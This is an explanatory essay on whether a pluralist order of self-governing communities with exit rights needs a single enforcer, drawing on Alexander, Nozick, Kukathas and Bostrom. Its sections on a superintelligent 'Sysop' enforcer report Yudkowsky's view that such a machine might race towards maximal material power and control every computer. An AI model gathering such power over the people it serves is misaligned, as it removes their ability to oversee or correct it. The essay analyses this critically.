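# Does Guaranteeing Pluralism Require a Single Enforcer, and Could It Stay Neutral?

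## The problem of guaranteeing coexistence and exit

Enforced pluralism is an order in which communities with different values live side by side under a few common rules backed by force. A community can be any group that governs itself according to its own values, such as a commune, a state or a society of digital minds. The common rules are that no community may attack another or stop its members from leaving. The right to leave, called the exit right, includes joining another community or founding a new one. The enforcer is whatever compels obedience to these rules, and it could be a person, a public body, a machine or an alliance.

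The arrangement attracts people who fear both that groups might compete until the strongest conquers the rest and that some authority might end the competition by making everyone live by one set of values. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander traces the dilemma to Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes's king stops the war of all against all by crushing anyone who starts a fight. His subjects then face possible tyranny, and factions can use the law against each other. Catholics who no longer kill Protestants, for example, can still ban Protestantism. Liberal states responded by forbidding this use of the law too. They protect religion and speech, and they hold all sides to one neutral principle, that people may do as they like unless they harm others.

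People disagree about what counts as harm. Alexander distinguishes a strict principle, which covers only violence and theft, from a loose one, which also covers indirect harms such as the effects of tobacco advertising or the erosion of trust in a neighbourhood. Hardly anyone accepts the strict principle in full, because surroundings do affect how people live. But under the loose principle, every faction can claim that its opponents' habits damage society, and the struggle to control other people starts again. Alexander proposes letting people who care about their moral surroundings build them separately. Someone who wants no cigarette billboards and someone who wants no regulation of business then do not have to win an argument against each other.

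### The Archipelago

In Alexander's thought experiment a wizard reveals an unmapped archipelago and gives a free ship to any group of like-minded friends large enough to found a self-sustaining colony. Religious conservatives settle one island, campaigners for social justice another, and believers in unregulated capitalism a third. Most colonies write a charter and admit only people who agree with it. The charter may set up a direct democracy or an absolute monarch. (Alexander notes the resemblance to a libertarian utopia that the philosopher Robert Nozick had proposed.) The wizard then organises the islands under a united government, UniGov, which has a growing list of duties:

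- It stops wars. Every community contributes to a common military, whose only job at the outset is to defeat anyone who invades a neighbour.
- It stops cross-border harms. If one island's carbon emissions threaten to ruin another, UniGov orders it to stop, and the military backs the order.
- It blocks unwanted media and goods. Each community decides how much contact it wants with the others, and nobody may broadcast to it or import televisions against its wishes.
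- It guarantees exit. A member who wants to leave goes to the local UniGov embassy and receives a free ticket out. Alexander has UniGov destroy a city that uses any coercion to keep her.
- It regulates child-rearing and teaches children about exit. Every child takes a class, from a UniGov representative, on the other communities and on how to ask to leave.
- It taxes people who exploit moves between communities, such as parents who use one island's expensive schools and then move away to escape the taxes that pay for them.

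UniGov also runs a capital that admits anyone, as a default for people with no preference about where to live. Alexander says that UniGov does very little apart from its work with children and taxes. Even so, somebody in UniGov must decide which emissions count as an attack on a neighbour and what children should be told about neighbouring islands, and people disagree about whether anyone could do this fairly.

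Much of the list follows from the right to exit, which requires more than permission to leave. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), a book on communities that might succeed the nation state, makes knowledge of other communities a right that nobody can give up, since people cannot leave for places they have never heard of. In the book's view, exit takes priority when it conflicts with a community's integrity. A person who freely joins a strict community therefore keeps the right to a basic education and to observe life elsewhere, and someone who volunteers for servitude might have to post a deposit large enough to pay for a later departure.

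Alexander himself doubts that merely permitting people to leave achieves much. Americans can move among fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, but few do so for political reasons because property, friends, family and jobs keep them where they are. Digital minds raise another difficulty, since a designer could build one that never wants to leave, however badly its life goes. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum of hopes for the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), points out that an enforcer could prevent this only by controlling what kinds of mind anyone may create. Making exit a more realistic option therefore tends to expand the enforcer's role.

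### Four claims that conflict

The wizard hides a problem. He has no wish to rule, and he could smite warmongers himself if he chose. Without him, it becomes unclear why a powerful island would obey UniGov, and equally unclear what would hold UniGov to its list. Alexander describes islanders who are patriotic about the Archipelago and mostly happy to pay its taxes, but he leaves open who commands its military. The difficulty comes down to four claims, each of which seems true:

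1. The common rules must hold against the strongest violator.
2. Making them hold takes power superior to that violator's.
3. Whoever has superior power can impose its own values on everyone else.
4. Pluralism requires that nobody can impose their values on everyone else.

Suppose that one devout island grows rich and arms itself until no neighbour could resist it. If the common rules bind only weaker islands, a daughter who wants to leave this one depends on the goodwill of its rulers, and her right to exit doesn't protect her if they refuse. To get her out against their will, UniGov must be able to defeat them. But a military that can destroy a city for closing the road to an embassy can also destroy it for preaching the wrong doctrine. Guaranteeing exit therefore requires a power that is able to impose its values on the islands, which pluralism was supposed to rule out.

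*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) gives a reason to worry about even well-meaning enforcers. Every objective function, the measure of success that an AI system tries to maximise, favours some values over others. A system that optimises on everybody's behalf therefore settles disagreements that an open society deliberately leaves unsettled, and it may push people towards conformity. This applies most to an enforcer with broad goals, such as maximising welfare across all the islands. An enforcer that only forbids invasion and kidnapping settles fewer disagreements, although it still ranks a member's freedom to leave above her community's wish to keep her.

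*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* states the same difficulty in terms of exit. For exit rights to hold against any entity, some mechanism must be able to override that entity, and nobody can exit from that mechanism. The survey argues that this is probably not fatal, since liberal states already work that way. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an unhappy citizen of one liberal state can sometimes move to another, while an islander who objects to UniGov will live under it on every island in the Archipelago.

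Two further dangers, value drift and capture, can arise over time. Value drift is an unauthorised change in the enforcer's aims or in how it interprets its mandate. UniGov's officials might begin by treating carbon emissions as a cross-border harm and, some generations later, treat a neighbour's sermons as one. Each official would have extended the last precedent slightly, and Alexander's loose principle of harm would have returned without anyone choosing it. Capture means the enforcer's power comes to serve one person, faction or community. If officers from a single island filled the high command, the military might ignore it when that island detained its dissidents. Both dangers are hard to guard against, partly because the written rules could stay the same.

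### What a singleton is

Much of the writing on this problem uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers include the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, as could a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart.

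This definition does not require uniformity. Bostrom allows for a singleton that contains an enormous variety of agents pursuing separate goals, as a liberal democracy does. He also imagines a superintelligent machine that its inhabitants would almost never notice, because it only enforces background conditions such as security. That machine comes close to what enforced pluralism seems to need. But Bostrom observes that in a world of many states, people can emigrate from a failing one or look to a better neighbour as a model for reform, and that these protections would not operate inside a bad singleton. A right to leave one's community would not protect people from the singleton itself.

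Discussions of the subject often conflate a single final decision-maker (a singleton), a single holder of force and a world government. An army might outgun every community and still take its orders from a council of those communities, so the holder of force would not be the final decision-maker. A world government is only one kind of singleton, and it would not be one if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth.

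UniGov levies taxes and hands out ships for settling empty land, so it has much of the control that Bostrom describes. It is unclear whether it could defeat every threat to its supremacy. Alexander mentions a "barbaric outside world" beyond the Archipelago, and he does not say whether a league of islands could overthrow UniGov by withholding contributions.

Bostrom's definition of a singleton also covers a moral code that enforces itself. Such a code might tell its followers to treat other followers better than outsiders. Once enough agents have adopted it and can monitor one another well enough, joining serves the holdouts' own interests, and the code spreads to everyone. If it is prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton, even with no seat of government or common army. He says the same of a world in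 which all advanced cultures come to share fundamentally the same values, though such a world would have little diversity of values left to protect.

Communities that jointly punished every community that attacked another or prevented its own members from leaving might therefore form a singleton, even with no government above them. They might not, because a ban on two kinds of conduct may be too limited to count as coordinating towards a goal. Either way, whether pluralism needs a singleton is a separate question from whether it needs a single enforcer above the communities.

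### Pluralism after superintelligence

Writers on the long-term future have taken up the problem because they expect very capable AI to widen the gaps in power that an enforcer would have to police. In *Viatopia* (2026), William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research institute Forethought, argues against steering towards a chosen perfect society, because past utopias mostly look dystopian now. He also rejects merely solving urgent problems one at a time. He recommends aiming for viatopia, a halfway condition from which a society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future would contain. His provisional list of its features includes the ability to coordinate to avoid war, a wide range of futures still open, and enough stability that its structures "cannot be easily overturned". He does not say who or what would stop people from overturning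 them. His earlier Forethought essay, *How to Make the Future Better*, lists preventing autocracy after AGI as one way to keep options open, so a protector strong enough to become an autocrat would be an awkward choice.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, reply that ordinary liberal institutions deserve more trust. They think the danger of one set of values becoming permanent depends mainly on whether a "dominant institution" could emerge, and they see no obvious path to one if AGI arrives in liberal democracies, where elections, separated powers and individual rights all work against it. Their picture of a civilisation spread across space resembles a vast Archipelago. Some planets govern themselves in near isolation, while federations link many others, and wider federations require less of their members. Large regions have agreed to basic rules for peaceful relations. Agreement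 explains how such rules begin, but the original problem returns if one planet later becomes the strongest and stops accepting them.

There is no consensus on an answer. In *summary of our workshop on post agi outcomes*, an organiser concluded that the best plan still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* adds that a framework for protecting pluralism may have to be nearly impossible to change, which looks like a way of imposing values. It suggests, as a partial remedy, that the framework could resemble a constitution, which people can amend when there is broad agreement.

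Three answers to the paradox have serious defenders, and they differ over which of the four claims to give up. Those who favour a single enforcer accept that it could impose its values and look for ways to ensure that it never does. Others hold that no enforcer can be neutral and would do without one, even if the common rules then sometimes fail to restrain the strong. Supporters of coalition enforcement deny that superior power must belong to a single party. They would have the communities police one another by acting together against any member that breaks the rules.

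## The case for a single enforcer

The best-known argument for a single enforcer comes from Nozick (1974), who wanted the state to do very little. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* begins with people who have no government but do have rights to life, liberty and property. These rights limit what anyone may do to a person, even for a good end. *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Nozick denies that a gain to some people can outweigh a loss to someone else, because each person has only one life to lead. An official who broke up a peaceful commune to make ten other communities happier would therefore wrong the commune's members.

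Individualist anarchists such as the economist Murray Rothbard used similar rights to argue that every state is immoral, because it punishes people who enforce their own rights and makes some people pay to protect others. Nozick answers that a very limited state could grow out of anarchy without anyone intending it or violating anyone's rights.

### From protection agencies to a minimal state

In Nozick's story, people first form associations whose members answer each other's calls for help. Everyone is always on call, which is inconvenient, and the arrangement breaks down when two members quarrel and each demands help against the other. The associations that survive therefore adopt a procedure for finding out who is in the right. They also start to pay specialists, and companies soon sell protection policies at different prices.

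The difficulty comes when clients of two companies are in dispute and the companies reach opposite verdicts. One company sets out to punish a man whom the other has promised to defend. Nozick thinks that only three outcomes are worth considering:

- One company always wins the fights, and the loser's clients move to the winner.
- Each company wins near its own headquarters. Clients on the wrong side of the line move house or change companies, and each company ends up alone in its own territory.
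- The companies are equally strong and want to avoid expensive battles. They agree to obey a third party, such as an appeals court, whenever their verdicts differ. Both survive as parts of "one unified federal judicial system".

Whichever happens, almost everyone in an area ends up under a common system for judging disputes and enforcing rights. Companies that can agree on a court might also agree to shut out competitors. Nozick explains why the market for protection, unlike the market for bread, does not keep many rival sellers. A protection policy is worth less if the neighbours have a stronger protector, whereas a loaf is just as filling if the neighbours buy a better one. Protectors also come into violent conflict with one another as well as competing for customers. A company that loses clients to a stronger rival becomes even less attractive to the clients who remain. In an endnote,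 Nozick claims, but leaves the reader to prove, that the result is the same when no company is strongest because A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

The story assumes that the companies try to respect people's rights. Nozick also considers an "outlaw" company that attacks people. Other companies might unite against it. Customers might boycott its clients, although he thinks this would work only on very optimistic assumptions about the boycott's costs and what people could keep secret. Unlike a state, a company that plundered openly would not benefit from citizens' belief that they ought to obey it. So until one company becomes dominant, the main defence against an aggressor is an alliance of other companies, and Nozick gives no argument that the alliance would hold together.

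A dominant company is not yet a state, because some people don't sign up and still enforce their own rights. *Robert Nozick*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the two remaining steps. Suppose a hermit suspects one of the company's clients of stealing his goat, and he decides guilt by tossing a coin. Everyone has the right to resist an unreliable procedure, and the clients have passed that right to the company, so it may stop him. It may do so before he punishes an innocent person, because the risk is reason enough. The company may also stop anyone else whose methods are unreliable, and so it acquires a monopoly on force. Nozick calls the result an ultraminimal state, since it still protects only the people who pay.

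The hermit is worse off because he can no longer enforce his own rights. Nozick holds that people who forbid a risky activity owe compensation to anyone the ban disadvantages. The most practical compensation is protection, which the company gives the hermit at its clients' expense. Once the company protects everyone in his position in its territory, it has become a minimal state.

This falls short of a single enforcer for the whole Archipelago. If each company wins near home, the result is several leagues of islands, each dominant in its own area. Nozick expects about as much conflict at the borders between such territories as at borders between states. Whether one league would absorb the others depends on how quickly military strength fades with distance. A single winner is more likely if weapons can reach every island equally well.

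Another gap appears if the customers are islands rather than individuals, because an island's rulers would then choose the company and pay its fees. A daughter who wanted to leave could find that her only protector worked for the people keeping her there.

### The minimal state as a framework for many utopias

Nozick also reaches the minimal state by asking what a utopia would be. He thinks the character of a community matters too much for anyone to settle it for anyone else. So he describes a framework in which people can found, join or leave communities of any kind, rather than one good society in detail, as most utopian writers do. No community may force its vision on the others. He argues that this framework is the minimal state. Utopia would be whatever people built inside it over a long time, and he declines to guess what that would be.

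The communities may impose rules that the state may not. In a nation, people can mostly avoid neighbours whose habits offend them, but in a small community they meet those neighbours every day. The members of a small community may also own its land jointly, which entitles them to decide its use. Nozick concedes that such rules are hard on someone whose community changes around her. It is more reasonable to tell a newcomer not to join than to tell a woman of sixty to leave her friends. As a remedy, he proposes that new members be able to sign a contract requiring the community to compensate them if it departs from an agreed structure. They can use the money to move.

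This leaves the central authority with less to do than Scott Alexander's UniGov, because it enforces the contract without judging the change. But people born in a community never signed a contract. Contracts can also stop people from leaving. Nozick believes a free system would allow someone to sell himself into slavery. A person could then sign away the right to exit, and an enforcer of contracts might have to send a runaway back.

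The central authority's main job is to stop communities from invading others or seizing their people and property. It also judges disputes that communities cannot settle peacefully and enforces the individual's right to leave. The right to leave raises hard cases. A community may have paid to train a doctor who promised to practise there and now wants to leave. A man who leaves may be abandoning his family or escaping punishment for a crime. Children must learn about other ways of life, but their community may not want them to hear of a place a hundred miles away with great sexual freedom. Nozick expects the principles for such cases to be complicated and does not try to work them out.

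He also asks how people would choose the authority and how they could ensure that it did its job and nothing else. He leaves the matter there, saying he has nothing special to add to the existing literature on federations, decentralisation and checks and balances, though he thinks it desirable that the authority's form stay open to improvement. He therefore describes an enforcer's work but not the safeguards, which are its opponents' main concern. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas, in a reply to Nozick, questions whether such an authority could be neutral at all.

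### Problems that independent powers may be unable to solve

Bostrom gives a reason to want a single decision-maker even if one would not arise on its own. When many independent powers share the top level of decision-making, each can act sensibly and all can still end up worse off. In an arms race between two islands, for example, both would prefer peace with few weapons to peace with many, because weapons are expensive. But each is safer with weapons if the other arms, and gains an advantage from them if the other does not, so both arm.

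A treaty would help if each island could inspect the other and someone would reliably punish cheating. Without an authority above the islands, other islands have to do the punishing, and each would rather let another fight the war. A superior authority could inspect both sides and make cheating pointless. Bostrom claims only that such problems "may be unsolvable" without one. States have agreed to limit some weapons without a world government, so his argument applies best where inspection is difficult or a single violation would be disastrous.

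Bostrom gives other examples. Competitors might rush to colonise space and burn up the resources they were racing for. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson, this happens unless there is a singleton. A state or small group might also gain a decisive lead in technology, perhaps through superintelligence, and use it to harm everyone else or take most of what they have. Bostrom admits that this group might then become a singleton itself, but he argues that one set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

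The slowest of these problems can arise without an aggressor. The traits that help a community multiply may not be the ones that make life in it good. One island might spend a third of its income on music and long holidays, while another puts everything into factories and new settlements. Over many generations, more and more of the world's people and wealth would belong to communities like the second. Bostrom sees no firm reason to think that evolutionary pressure always leads somewhere desirable. His *The Future of Human Evolution* gives a longer analysis. A singleton could change which traits succeed, for instance by taxing factories and subsidising holidays.

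A community whose resources grew only slightly faster than everyone else's could come to hold most resources without attacking anyone or stopping anyone from leaving. Suppose, using invented figures, that it starts with 1% of all resources and grows by 3% a year, while everyone else's resources grow by 2%. After *t* years, the ratio of its resources to everyone else's is (1/99) × (1.03/1.02)^*t*. The community holds half of all resources when this ratio reaches 1, so *t* = ln 99 / ln(1.03/1.02), or about 470 years. Its share is only 2.6% after the first century, but it passes 90% after roughly 700 years.

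Communities can obey the common rules perfectly and still lose the balance of power that makes the rules enforceable. A community with half of all resources could pay for as large a military as all the others combined. If communities funded the enforcer in proportion to their wealth, half its budget would come from the community it might have to fight.

The example requires the difference in growth to last almost five centuries, although the slower communities could copy whatever was working. Even those communities end up more than 11,000 times as rich as they began, so shortages of land or energy would probably disrupt this growth long before then. The faster-growing community might be growing because people like living there, and it might never use its strength against anyone. If it did, the others might be able to combine against it.

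Even a perfectly enforced ban on aggression would not stop this growth. To stop it, an enforcer would have to tax fast growers, limit what they could own or restrict how fast they reproduced. Bostrom's singleton has such powers by definition, but Nozick's state lacks them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the minimal state may tax people to pay for police, courts and an army but not to redistribute wealth. Nozick's state would have fewer occasions to impose its values because it does less, but a community could outgrow it. Bostrom's singleton could prevent that, but somebody would have to decide which communities were growing too fast, and that decision would favour some ways of life over others.

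Bostrom warns that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. He suggests that a good singleton might reduce this danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies inside itself, which would give an enforcer a practical reason to protect pluralism. He also warns that trying to create a singleton by force, in a world with other strong powers, could be costly and dangerous, as could trying to prevent one. He still thinks one is more likely than not to form eventually, because of the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, states and international bodies. If he is right, the practical choice is what kind of singleton to have.

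### A machine as the enforcer

Some people who expect superintelligent AI have imagined giving it the enforcer's job. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, called one version the Sysop Scenario, after the system operator of a computer network. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) starts from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are minds running on computers and live in independent cities called polises. The polises are at peace. Yudkowsky asks why they would be, and sees a problem whether attack or defence is stronger.

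If attack is stronger, one aggressor can take over every polis within its reach. He compares founding polises, each with its own superintelligence, to turning over cards from a deck, where anyone who keeps going will eventually find the ace of spades. If defence is stronger, the polises are safe from invasion, but the same defences stop outsiders from rescuing the inhabitants of a "hell polis", his term for one whose rulers create people in order to torture them. This makes a hell polis an especially bad case for the exit right.

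To illustrate the comparison with cards using made-up numbers, suppose each new polis independently has a 1% chance of producing an aggressor that nobody can stop. The chance of at least one such aggressor is about 63% among a hundred polises and over 99% among five hundred. A single Sysop with the same chance of going wrong would carry a 1% risk. This is a strong argument for having fewer independent superintelligences if the peaceful polises could not defeat an aggressor together. It also assumes that a Sysop is no harder to build safely than a polis, although the Sysop's job is much larger.

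In the Sysop Scenario, one superintelligence acts as the operating system for the Solar System and later for all of human space. Physical actions go through it, much as a computer program goes through the operating system to change a file. A person can do as she likes with the matter she controls, but if she tries to turn it into a laser aimed at somebody's house, she gets an "illegal operation" error. Communities might run virtual systems with their own rules on top of the Sysop, but it would step in if one tried to create and abuse a sentient being. It would also keep an unobtrusive presence on Earth in case people there tried the same thing.

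Yudkowsky says that the error message sounds like a child's fantasy, and he doubts that the real future would consist of communities like these. But the example shows how a machine might do better than an army. UniGov would destroy a city that held a member against her will, whereas a Sysop could let her out. To do this for everyone, the Sysop would have to know what was happening everywhere and be able to tell a captive from someone who had only quarrelled with her family.

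He also considers minds that can copy themselves, which could reproduce until everyone was poor, perhaps within seconds. He tentatively proposes dividing the Solar System equally among the six billion people then alive and requiring that each new citizen receive a minimum amount of matter, energy or computing power. Communities could then multiply only as far as their own shares allowed. This would not stop a community from growing by slowly buying up the shares of others.

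### Why a machine might not want more power

Yudkowsky argues that an engineered mind need not share the tendency to extend its own reach, which critics often attribute to any authority. He says people evolved an innate readiness to abuse power because it benefited ancestors who had it. An engineered mind has no such ancestors, and in his phrase "omnipotence does not imply meddlesomeness". Bostrom similarly accepts that some singletons would resemble large bureaucracies, which are often rigid and inclined to micromanage and to expand their powers, but he says it would be a mistake to assume that all of them would. His almost unnoticeable machine, for example, has no staff whose careers depend on a larger budget.

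This removes only one motive for expansion. A machine with no desire for power might still gather it for some other purpose, and Yudkowsky wants his machine to do so. He sees no good reason why it should not race towards the greatest material power it can obtain. He says this conclusion depends strictly on the claim that only humans can be corrupted by power. The job itself could also expand, because a Sysop that has to prevent anyone from abusing a digital mind must watch every computer that could run one. The question of whether a Sysop could change once it was in charge came up in an exchange in 2001.

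Yudkowsky predicted that a friendly superintelligence would choose the Sysop Scenario if the dangers of many independent polises proved real. He did not propose programming the scenario into an AI. The superintelligence would choose separate civilisations instead if it found that no single entity could be trusted with power, or that people who hated living under a Sysop would suffer more than the victims of hell polises. The case for a single enforcer therefore depends on evidence, which is a strength, but the superintelligence judging that evidence would also be the candidate for enforcer.

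Seven years later, in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he described a superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background, and vanishes when nobody needs it. He called this only his own idea of what would be good. He thought the machine's values should come from what all of humanity would agree on after reflection, not from its programmers' personal philosophies.

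Hanson objected in the comments that a preference for such a process is still somebody's preference, and that many people would regard an attempt to put the world under its control as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that someone who divides a pie into equal shares is not on the same moral level as someone who takes all of it, even if both are doing what they prefer. That is a fair point about dividing a pie, but the comparison is weaker for an enforcer because nobody could decline its control the way a person can decline a slice.

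Another problem with the vanishing machine is that something must maintain the rules after it goes. It might have changed the world so that people cannot break them, but then enforcement continues automatically and nobody can escape it. Otherwise the communities would have to enforce the rules themselves, and they would face the original problem again.

### One army or one final court

Not all of these arguments require a single owner of force, but the Sysop Scenario does, at least if defence is stronger than attack. To rescue people from a polis that nobody can break into, the enforcer must control what happens inside before the polis builds its defences. A court with no force of its own could order the prisoners' release, but nobody could carry out the order.

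Nozick's derivation can end with something weaker than a single enforcer. When his protection companies are equally strong, they keep their own guards and share a court, so they have a single procedure for final decisions but no single army. Bostrom's coordination argument is compatible with this arrangement, since a singleton needs only a single final decision-maker. The islands need inspections and reliable punishment to stop an arms race, and separate forces could provide both if they always obeyed a common decision.

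It is less clear why they would go on obeying. Nozick's companies accept the court because neither can expect to win by fighting. If one of them grew like the community in the example, it could eventually reject a ruling and defeat the others. A shared court therefore needs either some way to stop any member from outgrowing the rest or enough force of its own to defeat the largest member. If the court had that much force, the members would need some way to restrain it.

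## The case that no enforcer can be neutral

Like Nozick, Chandran Kukathas hopes for a world of many different communities, but he thinks a state would spoil it. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he describes a free society as an archipelago of "competing and overlapping jurisdictions" in which no authority ranks above the others.

Kukathas puts toleration first in his theory. Norton (2021) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* that other recent liberals tolerate a community only as far as some deeper value allows. For John Rawls that value is justice, and for Will Kymlicka it is personal autonomy, so both have a reason to intervene when a community violates it. Kukathas has no such reason. He thinks making people act against their consciences is a serious harm, and he would let communities run themselves illiberally because members who object can leave.

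### Why a state might be more than a framework

Kukathas (2012), in *E pluribus plurum*, denies that Nozick's framework for many utopias is the same as the minimal state. He says Nozick was wrong to reject anarchy, because Nozick's utopia is possible only outside a state. Mark Friedman, who defends Nozick, quotes the main steps of the argument in Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia*.

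Even a minimal state has to collect taxes, and any tax makes some ways of life harder to afford than others. Taxes might destroy communities that produce no "significant surplus". Suppose a monastery island produces 1,000 coins' worth of goods per person and needs 950 to survive, while a trading island produces 20,000 per person and needs 10,000 to go on living as it does. A 5% tax takes 50 coins from each monk, which is his entire surplus, and 1,000 from each trader, which is a tenth of his. Taxing only surpluses would take less from the monks, but communities that chose to produce more would then pay for the defence of those that chose to produce little.

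The state must also decide how easy it should be to leave. It could pay for a ticket, or for a ticket and six months' rent, and each choice changes which communities keep their members. Finally, Kukathas says that the state "will never be merely a framework" because it offers people a way of life of its own. Unlike other communities, it can use force to defend that way of life, and can tax and reorganise society in its own interests. UniGov fits this description quite well, because its capital competes for residents with the islands that UniGov polices.

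Friedman replies that Kukathas has misunderstood Nozick's aim. Nozick claimed only that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights, and that this is enough to make it legitimate. He did not claim that it would work better than anarchy. Friedman compares it to the price of a can of tomato sauce in a truly free market, which we presume is right because of how it came about. If people would freely bargain their way out of anarchy, nobody could force them back into it without violating their rights. In Friedman's view, Kukathas's complaints about the character of states apply to actual states, which Nozick never said anyone should obey.

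This answers the charge that a minimal state is illegitimate, but an enforcer that arose legitimately could still favour some communities. Friedman treats whether a state would protect the framework in practice as a separate question, which Nozick did not investigate. Some of Kukathas's points would also apply even if every official meant well, because the state would still have to tax the monks and set the price of a ticket.

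Friedman does offer one practical argument. He knows of no territory where an orderly anarchy protects people's rights, and he thinks it should give us pause that people have so consistently ended up with states, even corrupt ones.

### A federation without a final court

Kukathas describes the alternative more fully in a 2009 article, *Two Constructions of Libertarianism*. He imagines two societies that both begin with the principles that people own themselves and that nobody may start violence, but that differ over whom the ban on violence protects.

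In the Federation of Liberty, outsiders may use force only to defend themselves. If a community holds members against their will, its neighbours may broadcast to the captives, but they may not stop its rulers from jamming the signal, and they may not invade. Anyone who escapes can take shelter elsewhere, and nobody has to send her back. In the Union of Liberty, the ban on violence applies inside communities as well, so outsiders may rescue people whose own community mistreats them. That sounds better, but Kukathas argues that it leads by steps to a supreme power:

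- People disagree about what liberty requires, so the Union must make one interpretation binding on everyone.
- Communities cannot judge their own cases, because offenders would acquit themselves.
- A central court must therefore have the last word on when anyone may intervene, and on who may do it.
- The most powerful communities will try to influence the court, and they will probably capture it.

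The Union has a much bigger job than UniGov. It would have to strike down tariffs and drug laws, and Kukathas doubts that it could let the Hutterites, a Christian group that holds property in common, carry on as they are. An enforcer with only two rules would have far fewer disputes to settle, but it would still need the last word on some of them. Alexander's UniGov would punish "the slightest amount of coercion" against someone who wants to leave, and people will disagree about whether that covers a father who disinherits his daughter, or a congregation that stops speaking to her.

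Kukathas concedes that the Federation might not contain a single community that values liberty, and that even slavery might be lawful in it. Captives may appoint agents to rescue them, but someone who is locked in may be unable to appoint anyone, and a would-be rescuer has no right to search the premises on suspicion. He still prefers the Federation because he thinks no power should be a final court of appeal from which nobody can dissent. He adds that a strong union does not reliably protect liberty either, since the United States accommodated slavery under what he considers the most libertarian constitution the world had known.

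Of the four conflicting claims, Kukathas gives up the claim that the common rules must hold against the strongest violator. His Federation recognises a right to leave and offers sanctuary to people who manage it, but does not guarantee that they can leave or that neighbouring communities will be safe from conquest. Lester, in *A Critical Commentary on Kukathas's 'Two Constructions of Libertarianism'*, objects that this is not libertarian. He also denies that protecting liberty inside communities requires a monopoly on law, and says that Kukathas has overlooked the arguments for anarchy against Nozick's minimal state. If Lester is right, several independent protectors could do the Union's work without a supreme court, though they would have to settle disagreements among themselves about who needed rescuing.

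### Who is able to leave

Kukathas's theory relies heavily on the right of exit. He calls it inalienable and the individual's only fundamental right, in passages from the 2003 book quoted in Fagan's *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* (2006). But he does not think leaving has to be easy. "The magnitude of the cost does not affect the freedom", he writes, in a line quoted in Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005). On this view, a woman who would lose her home, livelihood and family by leaving is still free to leave, provided nobody stops her.

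The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin (2002) argues in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* that people need a realistic right to leave their community, not merely a formal one. Girls in patriarchal communities often receive less schooling than their brothers, marry early, and grow up believing that their role is to obey, so the members with the strongest reasons to leave are often the least able to. Many of them also do not want to abandon their culture, and Okin thinks they are entitled to fair treatment within it.

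Fagan distinguishes three obstacles. A community may forbid something, such as marriage to an outsider. It may formally permit a choice but penalize it, for example with banishment. Or a person may lose her sense of who she is if she leaves. Fagan illustrates the last with research by Sawitri Saharso on abused Hindustani wives in the Netherlands. These women had the same legal right to divorce as any other Dutch wife, but they had learned that a wife must obey her husband unconditionally and that marriage made her a mature woman, and their parents would be disgraced if they came home. Fagan quotes one Hindu woman who said, "My culture is like blood coursing through every vein in my body." He grants that some women in this position do leave, but he objects to the assumption that everyone who has the right is about equally able to use it.

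An enforcer could address the first two obstacles by overruling a prohibition on leaving and by softening banishment with money and housing. It cannot do much about the last one except by changing how communities bring up their daughters, which means deciding what sort of people those daughters will become. So if Okin is right, her argument counts against Kukathas, whose Federation would do nothing for these women, but it also makes it harder to defend the hope that a minimal enforcer will be enough.

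Outsiders may also misjudge who needs help. Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear headscarves, partly to reassure their parents that school would not corrupt them. Many French feminists saw only subordination. Parekh tentatively reads Okin as wanting minority communities to reform themselves before they receive group rights, which he calls impractical, dangerous and counterproductive. An official deciding whether a girl had been coerced into wearing a headscarf could easily be wrong either way.

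Norton looks for a middle position. He would tolerate communities that discriminate or restrict speech, but he thinks people must have a real option to leave. In modern Western countries, that means everyone gets an education and can find some other means of support. Where exit is impossible, as for a small child whose parents refuse medical care, the state should step in. Otherwise the archipelago could become a "mosaic of tyrannies", a worry Kukathas attributes to his critics. These conditions are sensible and fairly few, but each gives the enforcer another judgment to make.

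### Neutral reasons and neutral results

Whether an enforcer could be neutral depends on what "neutral" means. An enforcer has neutrality of justification if its rules do not rest on the claim that one way of life is better than another. It has neutrality of effect if its rules leave every way of life equally easy to sustain. A ban on loud noise at night can have a neutral justification, since everybody needs sleep, but it is harder on a community that worships with drums at midnight than on one that prays in silence.

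UniGov's duties look quite different under the two tests.

| Duty | A justification that ranks no way of life | Who bears most of the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping invasions | Every community wants protection from conquest | Communities whose creed commands conquest, and poor ones that must help pay for the military |
| Stopping cross-border harms | Nobody should have to absorb a neighbour's damage | Industrial communities, and any whose habits come to count as harmful |
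| Blocking unwanted media | Each community sets its own limits | Missionary communities, and curious members of closed ones |
| Guaranteeing exit | People disagree about how to live and can change their minds | Communities that regard membership as a lifelong duty |
| Regulating child-rearing | Children cannot protect themselves | Communities with unusual views on medicine, discipline or when childhood ends |
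| Taxing people who exploit moves | People should help to pay for services they used | People who leave high-tax communities, including those who fled mistreatment |
| Running the capital | People with no preference need somewhere to live | Communities that lose residents to it |

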